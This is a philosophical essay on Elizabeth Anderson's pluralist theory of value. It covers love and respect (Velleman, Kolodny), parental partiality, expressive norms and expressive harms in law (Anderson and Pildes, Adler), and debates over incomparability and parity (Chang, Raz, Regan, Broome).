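If a parent's love doesn't depend on the child's qualities, it may depend on a value that everyone shares. In "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999), J. David Velleman argues that love and respect both respond to the dignity that everyone has as a rational being. Respect is the minimum this value requires, and love is an optional response that goes further. A man who loves a woman is so struck by her value that he drops the emotional defences he keeps up with most people, so she is able to hurt him. Velleman denies that love is a desire for her company or even her happiness, or for anything else, although such desires often accompany it.

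He then has to explain why people love so few others, given that everybody has the value that makes love appropriate. He answers that nobody can see a rational nature directly. People see how someone talks, laughs or walks across a room, and these things make the person vivid to them in only a few cases. On this view, the woman's laugh is how the man came to see her, not the thing that merits his love.

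Velleman also answers the question of substitutes. Two ten-pound notes can replace each other because they have the same value. But he follows Kant in thinking that dignity isn't a value for comparing people. Appreciating a woman's dignity means attending to her in particular, and a man who starts weighing her against her twin sister has stopped doing that.

Niko Kolodny disagrees in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003). He thinks the reason for loving someone is a relationship with them. A mother has reason to love her son because he is her son, and two friends have reason to love each other because of their friendship. On Kolodny's account, loving someone involves valuing both the person and the relationship for their own sakes, and partly consists in believing that the relationship makes it appropriate to value them in this way. The twin sister may have the same laugh and dignity, but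 she hasn't been married to him for eleven years. The account also explains why it makes sense for love to outlast the qualities that first attracted someone.

The case that best distinguishes them is a mother who feels nothing for her son. She seems to be failing to respond to a reason that she has and strangers don't. If love is always optional, as Velleman thinks, it is hard to say what she is missing, since she can respect the boy as much as she respects anyone. Infants and dogs are also a problem for Velleman. A newborn can't yet reflect on reasons, so Velleman has to appeal to capacities it will develop later, but a dog will never develop them.

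Kolodny's account has its own difficulties. A toddler seems to love her father without having any belief about what makes her love appropriate. And someone may love a colleague for years without telling him, though their only relationship is that they share an office, which looks like a weak reason for her love. One could call this infatuation, but it may have every other feature of love.

Anderson's remarks are closer to Kolodny's view. She thinks that radically different kinds of love are appropriate to different members of one's family, depending on how one is related to them. But she doesn't say that love requires a belief about the relationship, so toddlers aren't a problem for her view.

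### Loving one's own child more

If relationships help determine whom it is fitting to love, then fitting-attitude theories have a problem with partiality. It is fitting for a mother to love her own child more than a stranger's child who is equally lovable. If one thing is more valuable than another just when it is fitting to value it more, then her child is more valuable than the stranger's. But by the same reasoning the stranger's child is more valuable than hers, which is a contradiction. Jonas Olson, in "Fitting Attitude Analyses of Value and the Partiality Challenge" (2009), credits A. C. Ewing as one of the first to notice this problem.

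One solution is to count only the attitudes that are fitting for an observer with no ties to either child. This observer would care about both children equally, which is the right result. But such an observer could never fittingly love a child as a parent does, so the observer's attitudes can't help explain what makes children fitting objects of parental love.

It might be better to say that being lovable is relative to the person who loves, as being shameful is relative to the person who is ashamed. The contradiction then disappears, because each child is more lovable to its own parents. But we also lose the natural thought that the two children are equally lovable, which started the problem.

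Anderson distinguishes a thing's value from its importance to a particular person. Value depends on what anyone could rationally value if she were in the appropriate circumstances, while importance depends on what it makes sense for a particular person to value, given her own circumstances and characteristics. For example, if two children have different parents, anyone who was the parent of either child could rationally love that child as a parent, so the children are equal in value in this respect. Each child is still more important to its own parents, who don't have to think the other parents are mistaken to find their own child more important.

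This requires Anderson to deny that if it is fitting to love one person more than another, that person has greater value. She can easily deny it because she doesn't think of value as a single amount, but she still has to say which circumstances are appropriate. People have cited both shared parentage and shared skin colour as reasons to care more about some children than others, and her distinction alone doesn't explain what is wrong with citing skin colour. Kolodny likewise has to say which relationships are worth valuing. Both would need a further argument about what the relationship contributes to people's lives, which is easier to give for parenthood than for race.

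### Valuing one thing in two ways

We often value the same person or thing in more than one way. A café owner uses her barista's labour to make money, but she can also respect him by paying what she promised and being honest with him about the job. Kant allowed for this, since he prohibited treating people *merely* as means. Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, asks why one kind of labour, such as pregnancy, should call for a respect that rules out any market use when other kinds don't. As with the barista, respect limits how an employer may use someone's work without forbidding its use, so anyone who wants to keep some kind of work off the market has to show more than that the workers deserve respect.

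It is less clear how someone values a painting she bought as an investment. A collector can know what her painting would sell for and still stop to look at it every morning, although *Are market norms and intrinsic valuation mutually exclusive?* collects statements by Marx, Arendt and Kant that suggest a price drives out other kinds of value. How she values the painting depends on what she would do if appreciation and profit conflicted. Dealers have cut up medieval manuscripts because the pages sold for more separately. If the collector would do the same to her painting, her enjoyment of it doesn't amount to much appreciation. But if she would refuse, she appreciates it even though it is also an investment.

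An heirloom tool can combine two modes of valuing more closely. Suppose a joiner works with a plane that belonged to her grandfather. She cherishes it for his sake, partly by using it, since he would have hated to see it in a glass case. But sharpening wears the blade away, so she will eventually have to choose between working with it and keeping it. A new blade of the same quality would let her go on working, but it wouldn't replace the one she cherishes.

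The five modes may not be enough to describe how people value wilderness. People use forests for timber and for walking, and they appreciate their beauty. The encyclopedia article *Respect* reports that it is controversial whether people can also respect forests. On Anderson's definition they can't, because a forest doesn't accept principles, and consideration applies only to the animals living there. People can still have recognition respect for a forest in Darwall's broad sense, by giving proper weight to the fact that it has stood for thousands of years. But many people who care about wilderness will never see the places they want to protect. Anderson's theory allows for this, because she thinks that someone can care about the stability of an endangered species' habitat without having any particular kind of experience. Awe may describe these people's attitude better than anything in the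 table.

People love their pets and treat them with consideration, and working dogs are also useful. A farmer can love his sheepdog and rely on her to bring in the flock. When she gets too old to be useful, it would be callous to have her put down for that reason. Even the owner of a family pet may have to decide whether to pay for an expensive operation. Sterri thinks people must value animals in both moral and economic terms, and warns that in a market society "priceless often means worthless". He proposes that an animal's economic value should reflect the moral worth of its life and not what consumers will pay. This would give the dog an economic value without treating her as a mere tool, although Anderson would doubt that this value could capture what the farmer owes her.

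Anderson's ranking settles some of these conflicts. If a higher mode of valuing is appropriate to something, people may use that thing only in ways the higher mode permits, so the farmer can work his dog but not to death. The ranking is less helpful when love and respect conflict. Suppose an elderly woman insists on staying in a house with steep stairs, and her son, who loves her, wants to move her somewhere safer. If he tricks her into moving, he acts for her sake but overrides her judgment. Velleman's view suggests that he shouldn't trick her, because if love goes beyond respect, it shouldn't permit anything that respect forbids. He should argue with her and perhaps install a handrail. But this answer works only if she understands the risk. If she has dementia, it may be unclear what respecting her involves, and Anderson's definition, which mentions both autonomy and rational interests,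 could support either leaving her in the house or moving her.

### From many responses to many values

Even if all these modes of valuing are genuine, it doesn't immediately follow that there are many values. A single value could still underlie all the valuable things and the many fitting responses to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls people who deny that a single value does so foundational pluralists.

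In *Virtue Ethics* (2003), Christine Swanton argues for pluralism from the variety of ways people should respond to things. As she describes the opposing view, the right response to a thing depends entirely on how much value it has. She replies that whether people should promote, protect, love or respect something often depends on its other features and on how they are related to it. For example, making a vase more beautiful never makes it right to stop appreciating the vase and start asking for its consent. So a monist who appeals only to amounts of value can't explain why vases and people call for such different treatment.

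Some monists can avoid this restriction by saying that one value calls for different responses in different circumstances, much as one fire gives a fireman reason to enter a building and everybody else reason to leave. Velleman's account of love, for example, should worry pluralists. If he is right, love and respect are very different attitudes that both respond to dignity, so there are more fitting attitudes than values behind them. Swanton, by contrast, thinks that people should respond to status and bonds as well as to value. If a mother's love responds to a bond, its difference from appreciation needn't reflect a second *value* in the child.

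Anderson could reply that her pluralism is primarily about attitudes, and that Velleman agrees that love and respect are different. But she also infers that there are many standards of value because there are many valuing attitudes. That inference is weaker than she suggests, because Velleman offers a single standard that makes sense of both love and respect.

A monist might go further and say that all good things share the property of being a fitting object of some favourable attitude or other. But Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that everything good is good in some particular way, and that a good fountain pen and a good logic book have nothing interesting in common merely because each is good in some way. The same seems true of a friend whom it is fitting to love and a saw that it is fitting to use. Calling both "fitting to value" groups them together without explaining why it is fitting to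 value either.

So a monist needs something more substantial that explains the whole range of responses. Velleman's notion of dignity covers persons, but not paintings or saws. Pleasure covers far more if it is a single thing. That is doubtful if the word applies to both taking a hot bath and following a mathematical proof. Ruth Chang warns that the simpler a monist's account of the good is, the less likely it is to explain the complexity of people's choices. A hedonist could reply that looking at paintings, feeding dogs and being loyal to friends are all ways of producing pleasure, and that these activities differ because paintings, dogs and friends differ.

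The hedonist's account explains reasonably well what people should *do*, but it works less well for attitudes. It implies that a man has reason to love his friend because loving him tends to make people happier. That is a benefit of having the attitude, just as escaping the demon is a benefit of valuing a cup of mud. To explain why the friend is a fitting object of love, the hedonist would have to find a reason in the friend, and the pleasure of loving him isn't one.

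## How actions express the way something is valued

A friend merits love, and the pleasure of loving him doesn't fully explain why. But knowing this doesn't tell a woman what to do when her friend is in hospital with a broken hip. Anderson's expressive theory of rational action is her account of how attitudes like love give people reasons to act.

### From an attitude to an act

The theory starts with a person who values someone or something in a way that makes sense. Expressive norms then determine which intentions and actions adequately show that attitude, and her act is rational if it meets these norms.

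Suppose Ruth visits her friend Tom in hospital because she cares about him. She goes for his sake, and her aim is for him to have company. His having company is a state of affairs, and Anderson thinks it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities or things involved in them. If Ruth didn't care about Tom, she would have no special reason to want him to have company.

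Now suppose Ruth goes because Tom owes her £200 and can't avoid her while he is stuck in bed. She may bring the same grapes and ask the same questions about his hip, but she is acting for her own sake, to get her money back. It's normal for a creditor to want her money, but a friend shouldn't treat a broken hip as an opportunity to collect it, so this visit doesn't express care for Tom, even if he enjoys it.

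A well-meant visit can also fall short. If Ruth goes for Tom's sake but talks for two hours about her own troubles while he struggles to stay awake, she expresses her care badly. If she is attentive and he sleeps through the visit, she doesn't achieve her aim, but she has still acted as a caring friend would. She also has some choice under the norms, since she could show the same care by telephoning him or feeding his cat.

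Anderson returned to the theory in 2000 in an article with Richard Pildes, a professor of law. Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, give expressive norms a standard form: take, or do not take, goal *G* as a reason for doing act *A*. They explain it with three plans, which they adapt from Korsgaard:

- I will stay away from my mother in hospital, so that she doesn't catch my illness.
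- I will stay away from my mother in hospital, to spare myself unpleasantness.
- I will stay away from the television, to spare myself unpleasantness.

Only the second plan seems wrong. The act can't be what makes it wrong, because the first plan involves the same act, and the goal can't be either, because the third plan has the same goal. Anderson and Pildes conclude that the fault lies in the connection between act and goal, since it is callous to treat one's own discomfort as a reason to stay away from a sick mother. A theory that judged only results would miss this, as would one that only prohibited types of act, such as lying or stealing.

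The standard form is a simplification, because people also have to consider effects they don't intend. Ruth might visit Tom for his sake while she has a bad cold. Cheering him up is a good reason to visit, but not if she is likely to make him ill. Anderson and Pildes accept that a complete norm would also specify which side effects should stop someone from acting.

Ruth can express care for Tom without aiming to. If she spent the visit thinking about what a caring friend she was being, she would pay less attention to him. Anderson and Pildes compare expressive norms to the rules of grammar. A speaker follows those rules while talking about something else, and the rules don't require her to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible.

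Consequences still matter in Anderson's theory. Someone who doesn't mind what happens to a person doesn't care about that person. According to Anderson and Pildes, consequences for people matter because people are worth caring about, and the consequences that matter are those that would concern anyone who cared about those people rationally. This leaves open whether a consequentialist could count adequate expression as one more benefit of an outcome.

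### What it takes to express an attitude

For Anderson and Pildes, to express a state of mind is to manifest it in speech or action. Communicating it also requires intending that other people recognize it, partly by recognizing that very intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, although she hopes nobody will notice. Similarly, Ruth can express her care for Tom by clearing his gutters while he is away, even if she never tells him.

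Expressing an attitude also differs from being caused by it. A cheerful musician can play music that expresses sadness. Excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, but their sleep doesn't express excitement.

Saying that one has an attitude is not enough to express it. Anderson and Pildes imagine a well-meaning government that puts up signs at public restrooms announcing that Jews are welcome. The signs may still express unease, because they draw attention to the religion of people who only wanted to use the restroom.

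People can therefore be mistaken about what their own actions express. In another example, a white man arriving at a hotel hands his car keys to the first black man he sees near the door, who is a guest in a business suit carrying a briefcase. The white man sincerely protests that he meant no offence, but he has still insulted the guest by assuming that a black man at a hotel entrance must be a valet.

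Neither the person on the receiving end nor the majority has the final say on what an action means. Anderson and Pildes recall that Americans used to accept that a man could respectfully compliment his female colleagues on their looks during business. Feminists argued that the habit treated women as ornaments rather than serious workers. Anderson and Pildes think the compliments were insulting even before most people saw them that way, because men didn't comment on one another's looks at work and the habit fitted a long history of keeping women out of responsible jobs. On their view, an action's meaning is public because people in the community could recognize it if they examined their own practices closely enough, even if they haven't yet.

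This lets a critic say that a whole society has misunderstood its own habits, but it also makes disagreements hard to settle. Two people who know a custom's history may still disagree about whether it is courteous or condescending. Anderson and Pildes can only tell them to keep interpreting, and there may be no single answer to find.

A public standard is also hard to reconcile with *rational* action. Someone from another culture may not know that failing to shake a person's hand shows disrespect. Anderson and Pildes hold people accountable for the public meanings of what they do, and it seems right that he should apologize once somebody explains. But it would be harsh to call him irrational for doing what would have been polite at home. Anderson could avoid this by judging what an act expresses separately from the person's choice. She could then say that the visitor's act didn't adequately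 express respect, but that he chose sensibly given what he knew.

### Whether valuing depends on shared norms

In her book, Anderson makes the stronger claim that nobody can honour, love or respect anything except "in a social setting that upholds norms" for doing so. On this view, people need shared norms both to value things in these ways and to show others that they do.

Anderson's example is honouring someone. When a judge retires, her colleagues may honour her by standing as she enters, applauding, and giving speeches about her career. These acts honour her only because people understand them as ways of showing honour. If nobody did, someone could still admire the judge but would have no way to honour her.

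Piper accepts this about honouring but thinks honouring is unusual. She compares it to promising and proclaiming, which depend on public performances more than on any particular feelings. A lawyer can join in honouring the judge while privately thinking her a fool, but he can't admire her for her wisdom while thinking that. So even if honouring depends on shared norms, admiration might not.

Piper illustrates her doubts with a television commercial. A man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her a small box that looks as if it holds a ring. Inside is a ceramic pin with a clown's face on it. She is astonished, he smiles uncomfortably, and a voice-over tells him to call a flower company next time. Piper suggests that he may have meant to present himself as a clown and symbolically give himself to her, or to tell her that he loves the clown behind her self-important manner. Either way,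 his failure to show her his feelings doesn't mean that he lacks them.

Piper also mentions people who conceal their feelings and people who can't find an adequate way to express them. She adds that if people could value something only by following shared norms for expressing that value, it would be hard to see how new ways of expressing it could arise, or why anyone would want to invent them.

These cases aren't equally damaging to Anderson. The suitor relies on shared norms even though he fails to meet them, since the restaurant and the wrapped box make clear that he wants to show the woman how much she means to him. His case is a problem if valuing requires *successful* expression, but not if it only requires a setting with norms for expressing love. Concealed feelings may not be a problem either. Suppose a man secretly loves a colleague and takes over her late shifts, telling her he needs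 the money. She doesn't recognize his love, but she could if she knew the facts.

New forms of expression are harder for Anderson to explain. Piper points out that Anderson says people should invent norms when their society lacks the ones they need to express valuations they endorse on reflection. But then they must have those valuations before the norms exist.

Anderson could reply that these people lack *adequate* norms but can still draw on others. The first people to leave flowers at the site of a road accident could borrow from the custom of leaving flowers on graves. Two men in a country that doesn't let them marry can still show their love by nursing each other through illness.

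This makes Anderson's two statements consistent, but it doesn't show that the men *need* the norms to love each other. They may have learned much of what they know about love from other people, but that concerns how people come to value things, not what valuing is. A toddler who loves her father has learned very little about how people are supposed to show love.

A weaker claim is that norms only make valuing recognizable, and that valuing is possible without them. This seems about right for love. A visitor to another country may have to learn how families there behave before she realizes that a father is being affectionate when he teases his son. But the father's love doesn't depend on her or anyone else recognizing it.

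The weaker claim is too weak for honouring, and respect seems to fall in between. Treating people according to principles they can accept doesn't require ceremony, but local customs help determine what counts as an intrusion on someone's privacy. A newcomer who doesn't know those customs may sincerely want to respect his neighbours but have little idea how. So Anderson would do better to ask how much each mode of valuing depends on norms than to make one claim about them all.

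Anderson could give up the stronger claim, that attitudes are impossible without public standards for expressing them, and lose little. Her theory of rational action only needs there to be public standards for expressing attitudes adequately. She would lose one argument for pluralism, that there are different ways of valuing because societies uphold different norms for expressing them. But she could still argue for pluralism from the attitudes themselves, since loving a child and appreciating a painting involve different patterns of emotion and attention.

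The later article comes closer to the weaker claim. In the book, Anderson writes that people who value a thing express "and thereby communicate" their regard for its importance. In the article, she and Pildes say that only a small part of expression is communication. They still think an attitude needs some expression to be fully real. If a father never takes his daughter's interests as reasons to help her, they say, he doesn't actually love her. This seems right, and it would be true even of a father and daughter living alone on an island.

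### Expression by governments

Anderson and Pildes also apply the theory to groups. They argue that a group has an attitude when its members are jointly committed to expressing it together. For example, every household on a street may dislike the same man. If the residents agree that their association will ignore personal dislikes, and it keeps inviting him to parties, the association is friendly to him even though none of its members is. Similarly, a law denying black citizens the vote would express contempt for them even if the lawmakers felt none and passed it just to please white voters.

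A person suffers what Anderson and Pildes call an expressive harm when others treat her according to principles that express a negative or inappropriate attitude toward her. If your neighbours toss their beer bottles onto your lawn, you have to look at the litter and pick it up, just as you would if the wind had blown the bottles out of their bin. The expressive harm is the disregard your neighbours show for you by throwing the bottles.

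Their clearest legal example is *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975). In 1970, Richmond, Virginia, was 52% black. The city then annexed land, which reduced the black share of its population to 42%. It had elected all nine council members by citywide vote, but after the annexation it switched to wards, four of which had large black majorities. The US Supreme Court held that the new wards gave black voters a fair share of power, so the annexation had no unlawful effect. But it held that the annexation would still be unlawful if the city had done it in order to discriminate, and it sent the case back to the lower court to examine the city's purpose.

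Anderson and Pildes take this to show that a state's purpose can make its action wrong even when the effects are acceptable. The case fits their theory but isn't strong evidence for it. The Voting Rights Act prohibited changes to elections that had a discriminatory purpose *or* effect, so the Court was partly following the statute, but it also said that an act with a discriminatory purpose would have "no legitimacy at all under our Constitution". A consequentialist could also support a rule against bad purposes, since harmful effects can be hard to prove and officials who set out to discriminate often succeed. In 2000, as the article was going to press, the Court voted 5–4 in *Reno v. Bossier Parish School Board* to limit the Richmond decision to annexations.

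### Adler's objection

Anderson and Pildes were responding to the legal scholar Matthew Adler, whose article had the same main title and appeared in the same issue of the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. In *Expressive Theories of Law*, Adler asks whether a law's meaning affects its moral status. He points out that a preference utilitarian may want the government to say something because saying it would satisfy people's preferences. She cares about the statement only for its effects, so this doesn't commit her to an expressive theory. An expressive theory has to give meaning some moral weight of its own, and Adler argues that no such theory is persuasive.

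Anderson and Pildes read his argument as a dilemma. If what matters is the government's utterance itself, it's hard to see why it should matter much. If what matters is how people react to it, a consequentialist can agree.

They reply that communication can change how people stand to one another, whatever its effect on their feelings. Once everybody understands that segregation laws express contempt for black citizens, the laws make those citizens a stigmatized caste, even if none of them comes to feel inferior. If the only wrong were psychological damage, they argue, a state would do no wrong by humiliating anyone tough enough to take it. This is a good objection to looking only at hurt feelings, but it is less effective against a consequentialist who thinks that being in a lower caste is itself a bad outcome.

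Their other reply is that Adler confuses expression with communication. They imagine a judge who tells a violent criminal that his crime was horrific and that the state condemns him for it, but then lets him go. The public would reasonably doubt that the judge meant what he said.

Adler answered them in the same issue with *Linguistic Meaning, Nonlinguistic "Expression," and the Multiple Variants of Expressivism*. He agrees that the two sides have largely failed to engage with each other. He had argued only that the *linguistic* meaning of an official's action isn't "foundationally relevant" to its moral status, and he takes no position on theories about the attitudes that actions express in other ways. So even if he is right, his argument doesn't affect the example of Ruth, whose visit to collect the debt was a poor way to treat a friend whether or not it had any linguistic meaning.

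One can raise a similar doubt about attitudes. Suppose an employer throws away a man's job application because of his race. Another candidate was better qualified and would have got the job anyway, and nobody ever learns what the employer did. The employer hasn't sent a message or changed who got the job, but on Anderson and Pildes's view the applicant has still suffered an expressive harm. A sceptic might reply that the employer has shown a bad character but did nothing wrong in turning down the weaker candidate. That seems mistaken here, because the applicant was entitled to have the employer consider him on the same terms as everyone else.

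The sceptic has a better case with the daughter who stays away from her mother to spare herself unpleasantness. Suppose she also has a contagious illness but hasn't thought about the risk of passing it on. Anderson and Pildes agree that someone in her position ought not to visit. Her reason for staying away is callous, and her mother would be hurt to learn of it. But since she ought to stay away anyway, it is hard to say what is wrong with her act, as opposed to her reason for it.

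## Comparing and choosing between goods without a common scale

Ruth may care about Tom and still be unable to visit him, for example because the hospital's visiting hour clashes with her daughter's school concert. Anderson denies that Ruth can measure her daughter and her friend by calculating which evening would have more value, so Anderson has to explain how Ruth can choose rationally without doing so.

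### Three claims about goods that differ

Philosophers who call two goods "incommensurable" may mean that the goods call for different modes of valuing, as a dog and a band saw do. They may mean that the goods share no unit of value, so neither is worth 20 units more than the other, or three times as much. Or they may mean that the goods can't be compared at all. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping "incommensurable" for goods that lack a common unit and "incomparable" for goods that can't be compared. Anderson and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz often write "incommensurable" when they mean "incomparable", which makes their arguments easy to misread.

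The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Greeks could find no common unit for the side and diagonal of a square, because the ratio of their lengths is not a ratio of whole numbers. But anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. Two goods can also be easy to compare without a common unit. If the woman who inherited her uncle's dog and band saw could save only one of them from a house fire, she should save the dog. She loves the dog and uses the saw, and she can make this comparison without knowing how many saws a dog is worth.

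So goods can call for different modes of valuing and still be comparable. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of papers on the subject makes a similar point about creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad painter whom Chang invents, so the difference between music and painting isn't enough to prevent a comparison. That difference therefore can't be enough to rule out comparing Mozart with Michelangelo, even if they were creative in such different ways that comparing them may seem impossible.

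The claim that people value goods in different ways supports the view that goods have no common unit of value. If one unit measured everything that matters about a child and a beach holiday, it would make sense to feel about losing the child as one feels about losing the holiday, only much more strongly. Anderson thinks this would flatten people's emotional lives. The argument counts against a unit meant to capture the whole value of both, but it doesn't rule out a scale for a narrower purpose, such as measuring what people are willing to pay.

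Comparisons also need a respect in which one thing is better than another. The dog is better to rescue, but the saw is better for cutting planks. Chang calls such a respect a covering value, and thinks that every comparison has one, even if nobody mentions it. If the proposed covering value doesn't apply to the things, she calls them noncomparable. Neither the number four nor a dream has a taste, so it makes no sense to ask which is tastier. Two things are incomparable only if the covering value applies to them but no relation of comparison holds between them.

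### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Raz thinks that many ordinary choices involve incomparable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes his best-known example, in which a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or an equally successful one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a small change to the example suggests that they are not equally good either.

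Suppose the lawyer's post pays £60,000 and the person makes these judgments about which career would be better for her:

1. The lawyer's post at £60,000 is neither better nor worse than the clarinettist's career.
2. The same lawyer's post at £61,000 is better than the post at £60,000.
3. The lawyer's post at £61,000 is still not better than the clarinettist's career.

If the original careers were exactly equal, anything better than one would be better than the other. The extra £1,000 would then make the lawyer's post better than the clarinettist's career, which contradicts the third judgment. So the careers weren't equal, and by the first judgment neither was better. If "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only possible relations, the careers are therefore incomparable.

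Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It relies only on some improvement being too small to decide the choice. Money can still matter, since a salary of £600,000 might well make the lawyer's post better.

### One utility function or several

A utility function also can't represent the three judgments, because its numbers must match the person's ranking exactly. Since she ranks neither the £60,000 post nor the clarinettist's career above the other, they must get the same number, say 10. The £61,000 post must get more than 10, because she ranks it above the £60,000 post. But then it also gets a higher number than the clarinettist's career, even though she doesn't rank it above that career.

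She could relax the rule and require only that better options get higher numbers. She could then assign 1 to the £60,000 post, 2 to the £61,000 post and 3 to the clarinettist's career. But someone who saw only the numbers would wrongly think that she ranked the clarinettist's career first.

A better solution is to use several functions at once, and to count one option as better than another exactly when *every* function gives it a higher number. Three functions are more than enough here:

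| | Lawyer, £60,000 | Lawyer, £61,000 | Clarinettist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second function | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third function | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All three functions rank the £61,000 post above the £60,000 post. The rank of the clarinettist's career relative to each post varies among the functions, so the set doesn't rank the career against either post, and neither does she. To construct such a set, one takes every complete ranking that agrees with the judgments she has made and writes a function for each. This works for any finite list of options, provided that her judgments of "better" never form a cycle and that she ranks *x* above *z* whenever she ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*.

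An incomplete ranking is therefore mathematically coherent. It can guide choice, since the person should never take the £60,000 post when the £61,000 one is available. But the functions don't determine whether she should become a lawyer or a clarinettist.

They also allow a bad sequence of choices. She might give up an offer of the £61,000 post for the clarinettist's career, because neither is better, and later give up that career for the £60,000 post, for the same reason. Each exchange looks permissible, but she ends up with a worse option than she started with. Chang warns that someone who kept making such exchanges could be left with a life barely worth living. A sensible person can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. That rule seems reasonable, but it makes what she may choose now depend on her past as well as on her current options.

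A set of functions also does not establish that the careers are incomparable. Chang imagines two philosophers, Eunice and Eunice\*, who differ only in that Eunice\* is slightly more technically proficient and slightly less clear. Different ways of weighing proficiency against clarity rank them differently, so a set of functions would not determine which of them ranks higher. But it would be odd to call two people so nearly equal in talent incomparable.

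### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Donald Regan, who defends comparability in the same collection, thinks that if any two things are specified well enough, either one is better or they are precisely equal. Careers are hard to compare because they involve money, talent, friendship, boredom and much else. He argues that this difficulty entitles a person to say only that she doesn't know which career is better, not that neither is. The true values of the lower-paid post, the higher-paid post and the clarinettist's career might be 100, 101 and 107, in which case people would hesitate just as they do now, but one utility function would represent all three careers.

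Chang replies with an appointments committee that has to compare Eunice, a metaphysician, with Janice, a moral philosopher. The members read everything the candidates have written, consult other experts and argue at length. They conclude that neither candidate is more talented, and a slight improvement in one of them wouldn't change their minds. Chang thinks this work gives them positive evidence for their conclusion, so they aren't simply reporting ignorance.

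This reply makes Regan's view less attractive but doesn't refute it, since even a careful committee can miss something. Anderson has a more direct answer. Regan means value as Moore understood it, which things have in some amount whether or not anyone can detect it. On Anderson's theory, if people would still be unwilling to rank the careers after a proper exchange of reasons, there is no hidden amount for them to discover.

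John Broome offers another explanation, that "better than" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and one more hair doesn't settle whether they are bald. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the lawyer's post is better than the clarinettist's career, and another £1,000 may not settle that either.

Chang proposes that the careers are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Two things are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She illustrates this with distance. One can know that London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart without knowing which is further north. Chang thinks a difference in value can likewise have a size without favouring either thing.

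Chang also uses Talentlessi to argue for parity. She imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and she finds it implausible that one small improvement could make a painter incomparable with Mozart. So Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal, they must be on a par.

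The argument is appealing, but it resembles a well-known paradox about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Perhaps comparability also fades gradually, with no single painter at whom it stops. If so, the small steps don't show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

Anderson doesn't have to decide between parity, vagueness and incomparability. A person choosing a career faces much the same problem on all three views, because none of them determines which option she should take.

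### Comparing for a purpose

Anderson approaches comparisons by asking why people need to make them. She does this in the third chapter of her book, which includes the section "A Pragmatic Theory of Comparative Value Judgments", and again in "Practical Reason and Incommensurable Goods", her paper in the 1997 collection. The paper's main principle is that two goods are incomparable if there is no good reason to compare their overall values. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, quotes the paper at length and attacks this principle.

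Anderson describes several situations in which there is no good reason to compare goods. The comparison may be pointless, as with an imagined guide to the ten billion greatest artworks of all time, which she thinks only "philistines, snobs, and prigs" would compile. People may want to leave room for a whim, as when picking a dessert. Or two goods may play such different roles in a person's thinking that comparing them directly would be incoherent.

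Chang answers that seemingly pointless comparisons can become useful. Comparing doggerel with subway graffiti may be silly, but judges would need to do it if both were entered in a youth art competition. A charity may have to choose between funding a Bach concerto and exhibiting a Picasso nude. Even someone who picks desserts on a whim may have reason to compare how nutritious they are. If every comparison has a use in some possible situation, Anderson's principle makes no two goods incomparable.

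Anderson could reply that the competition judges are comparing the entries for a prize, which doesn't give anyone a reason to compare their overall value for no particular purpose. Chang should be sympathetic, because she also thinks that comparisons make no sense without a covering value. But the reply leaves Anderson with the more modest claim that goods have no ranking apart from the purposes people have in comparing them. Goods could still be comparable whenever someone needs to choose.

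As an example of goods with different roles, Anderson describes a choice between saving one's mother's life and keeping a friendship. She thinks that people make such choices by considering what they owe their mothers and their friends in the circumstances, without declaring one more valuable on a common scale. Valuing someone in herself generally means giving her a status, which determines how people should treat her, rather than a weight, which measures how much of something there is to promote. The right choice is therefore one that will "give each good its due".

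Parents, for example, love each of their children rather than what Anderson calls an "aggregate child collective". A father of three expresses this love by looking after each child. If he loved the collective, he could neglect one child whenever this let him do slightly more for the other two, and he would have a reason to have more children simply to enlarge the collective. The principles that express his love are therefore distributive, meaning that they concern what each child gets rather than how to maximize a total.

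Chang argues that incomparability doesn't follow from this. A comparison doesn't require a common unit, and two things can differ in the quality of their value as well as its amount. Comparing options also doesn't commit anyone to choosing the best one, since a person might settle for one that is good enough. Nor does it commit them to caring only about consequences, since one option might be better at fulfilling a duty. Anderson may be right about status and weight, but that supports her case against common units and maximizing without settling whether the goods are comparable.

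This criticism seems right, but it does little to weaken what Anderson says about parents. A father can know that one child needs him more today without thinking of his children as parts of a total.

### Friendship and money

Friendship and money look like a better case for incomparability. Chang imagines an eccentric billionaire offering her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Raz thinks that friends would be indignant at such an offer and refuse it. He adds that they wouldn't buy a friendship either, which they should be willing to do if they thought friendship was simply better than money. He concludes that being a friend requires believing that friendship and money are incomparable.

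Chang finds this hard to accept. If she judges that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar, she surely doesn't stop being Eve's friend. And people could refuse to trade friendship for money, or money for friendship, because they rank avoiding the trade first, the friendship second and the money third.

Chang also points out that incomparability is symmetrical: if friendship and money can't be compared, neither is better than the other. But Anderson thinks friendship is a *higher* good than money. She tries to combine the two ideas by saying that "we reject commensuration in favor of hierarchy". Chang replies that a hierarchy is already a comparison. On Chang's account, one good is higher than another if it is better and would remain better however much one improved the other, for instance by adding more money. She applies this to particular friendships, not friendship in general,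 because she doubts that her strained acquaintance with the local butcher is worth more than a million dollars.

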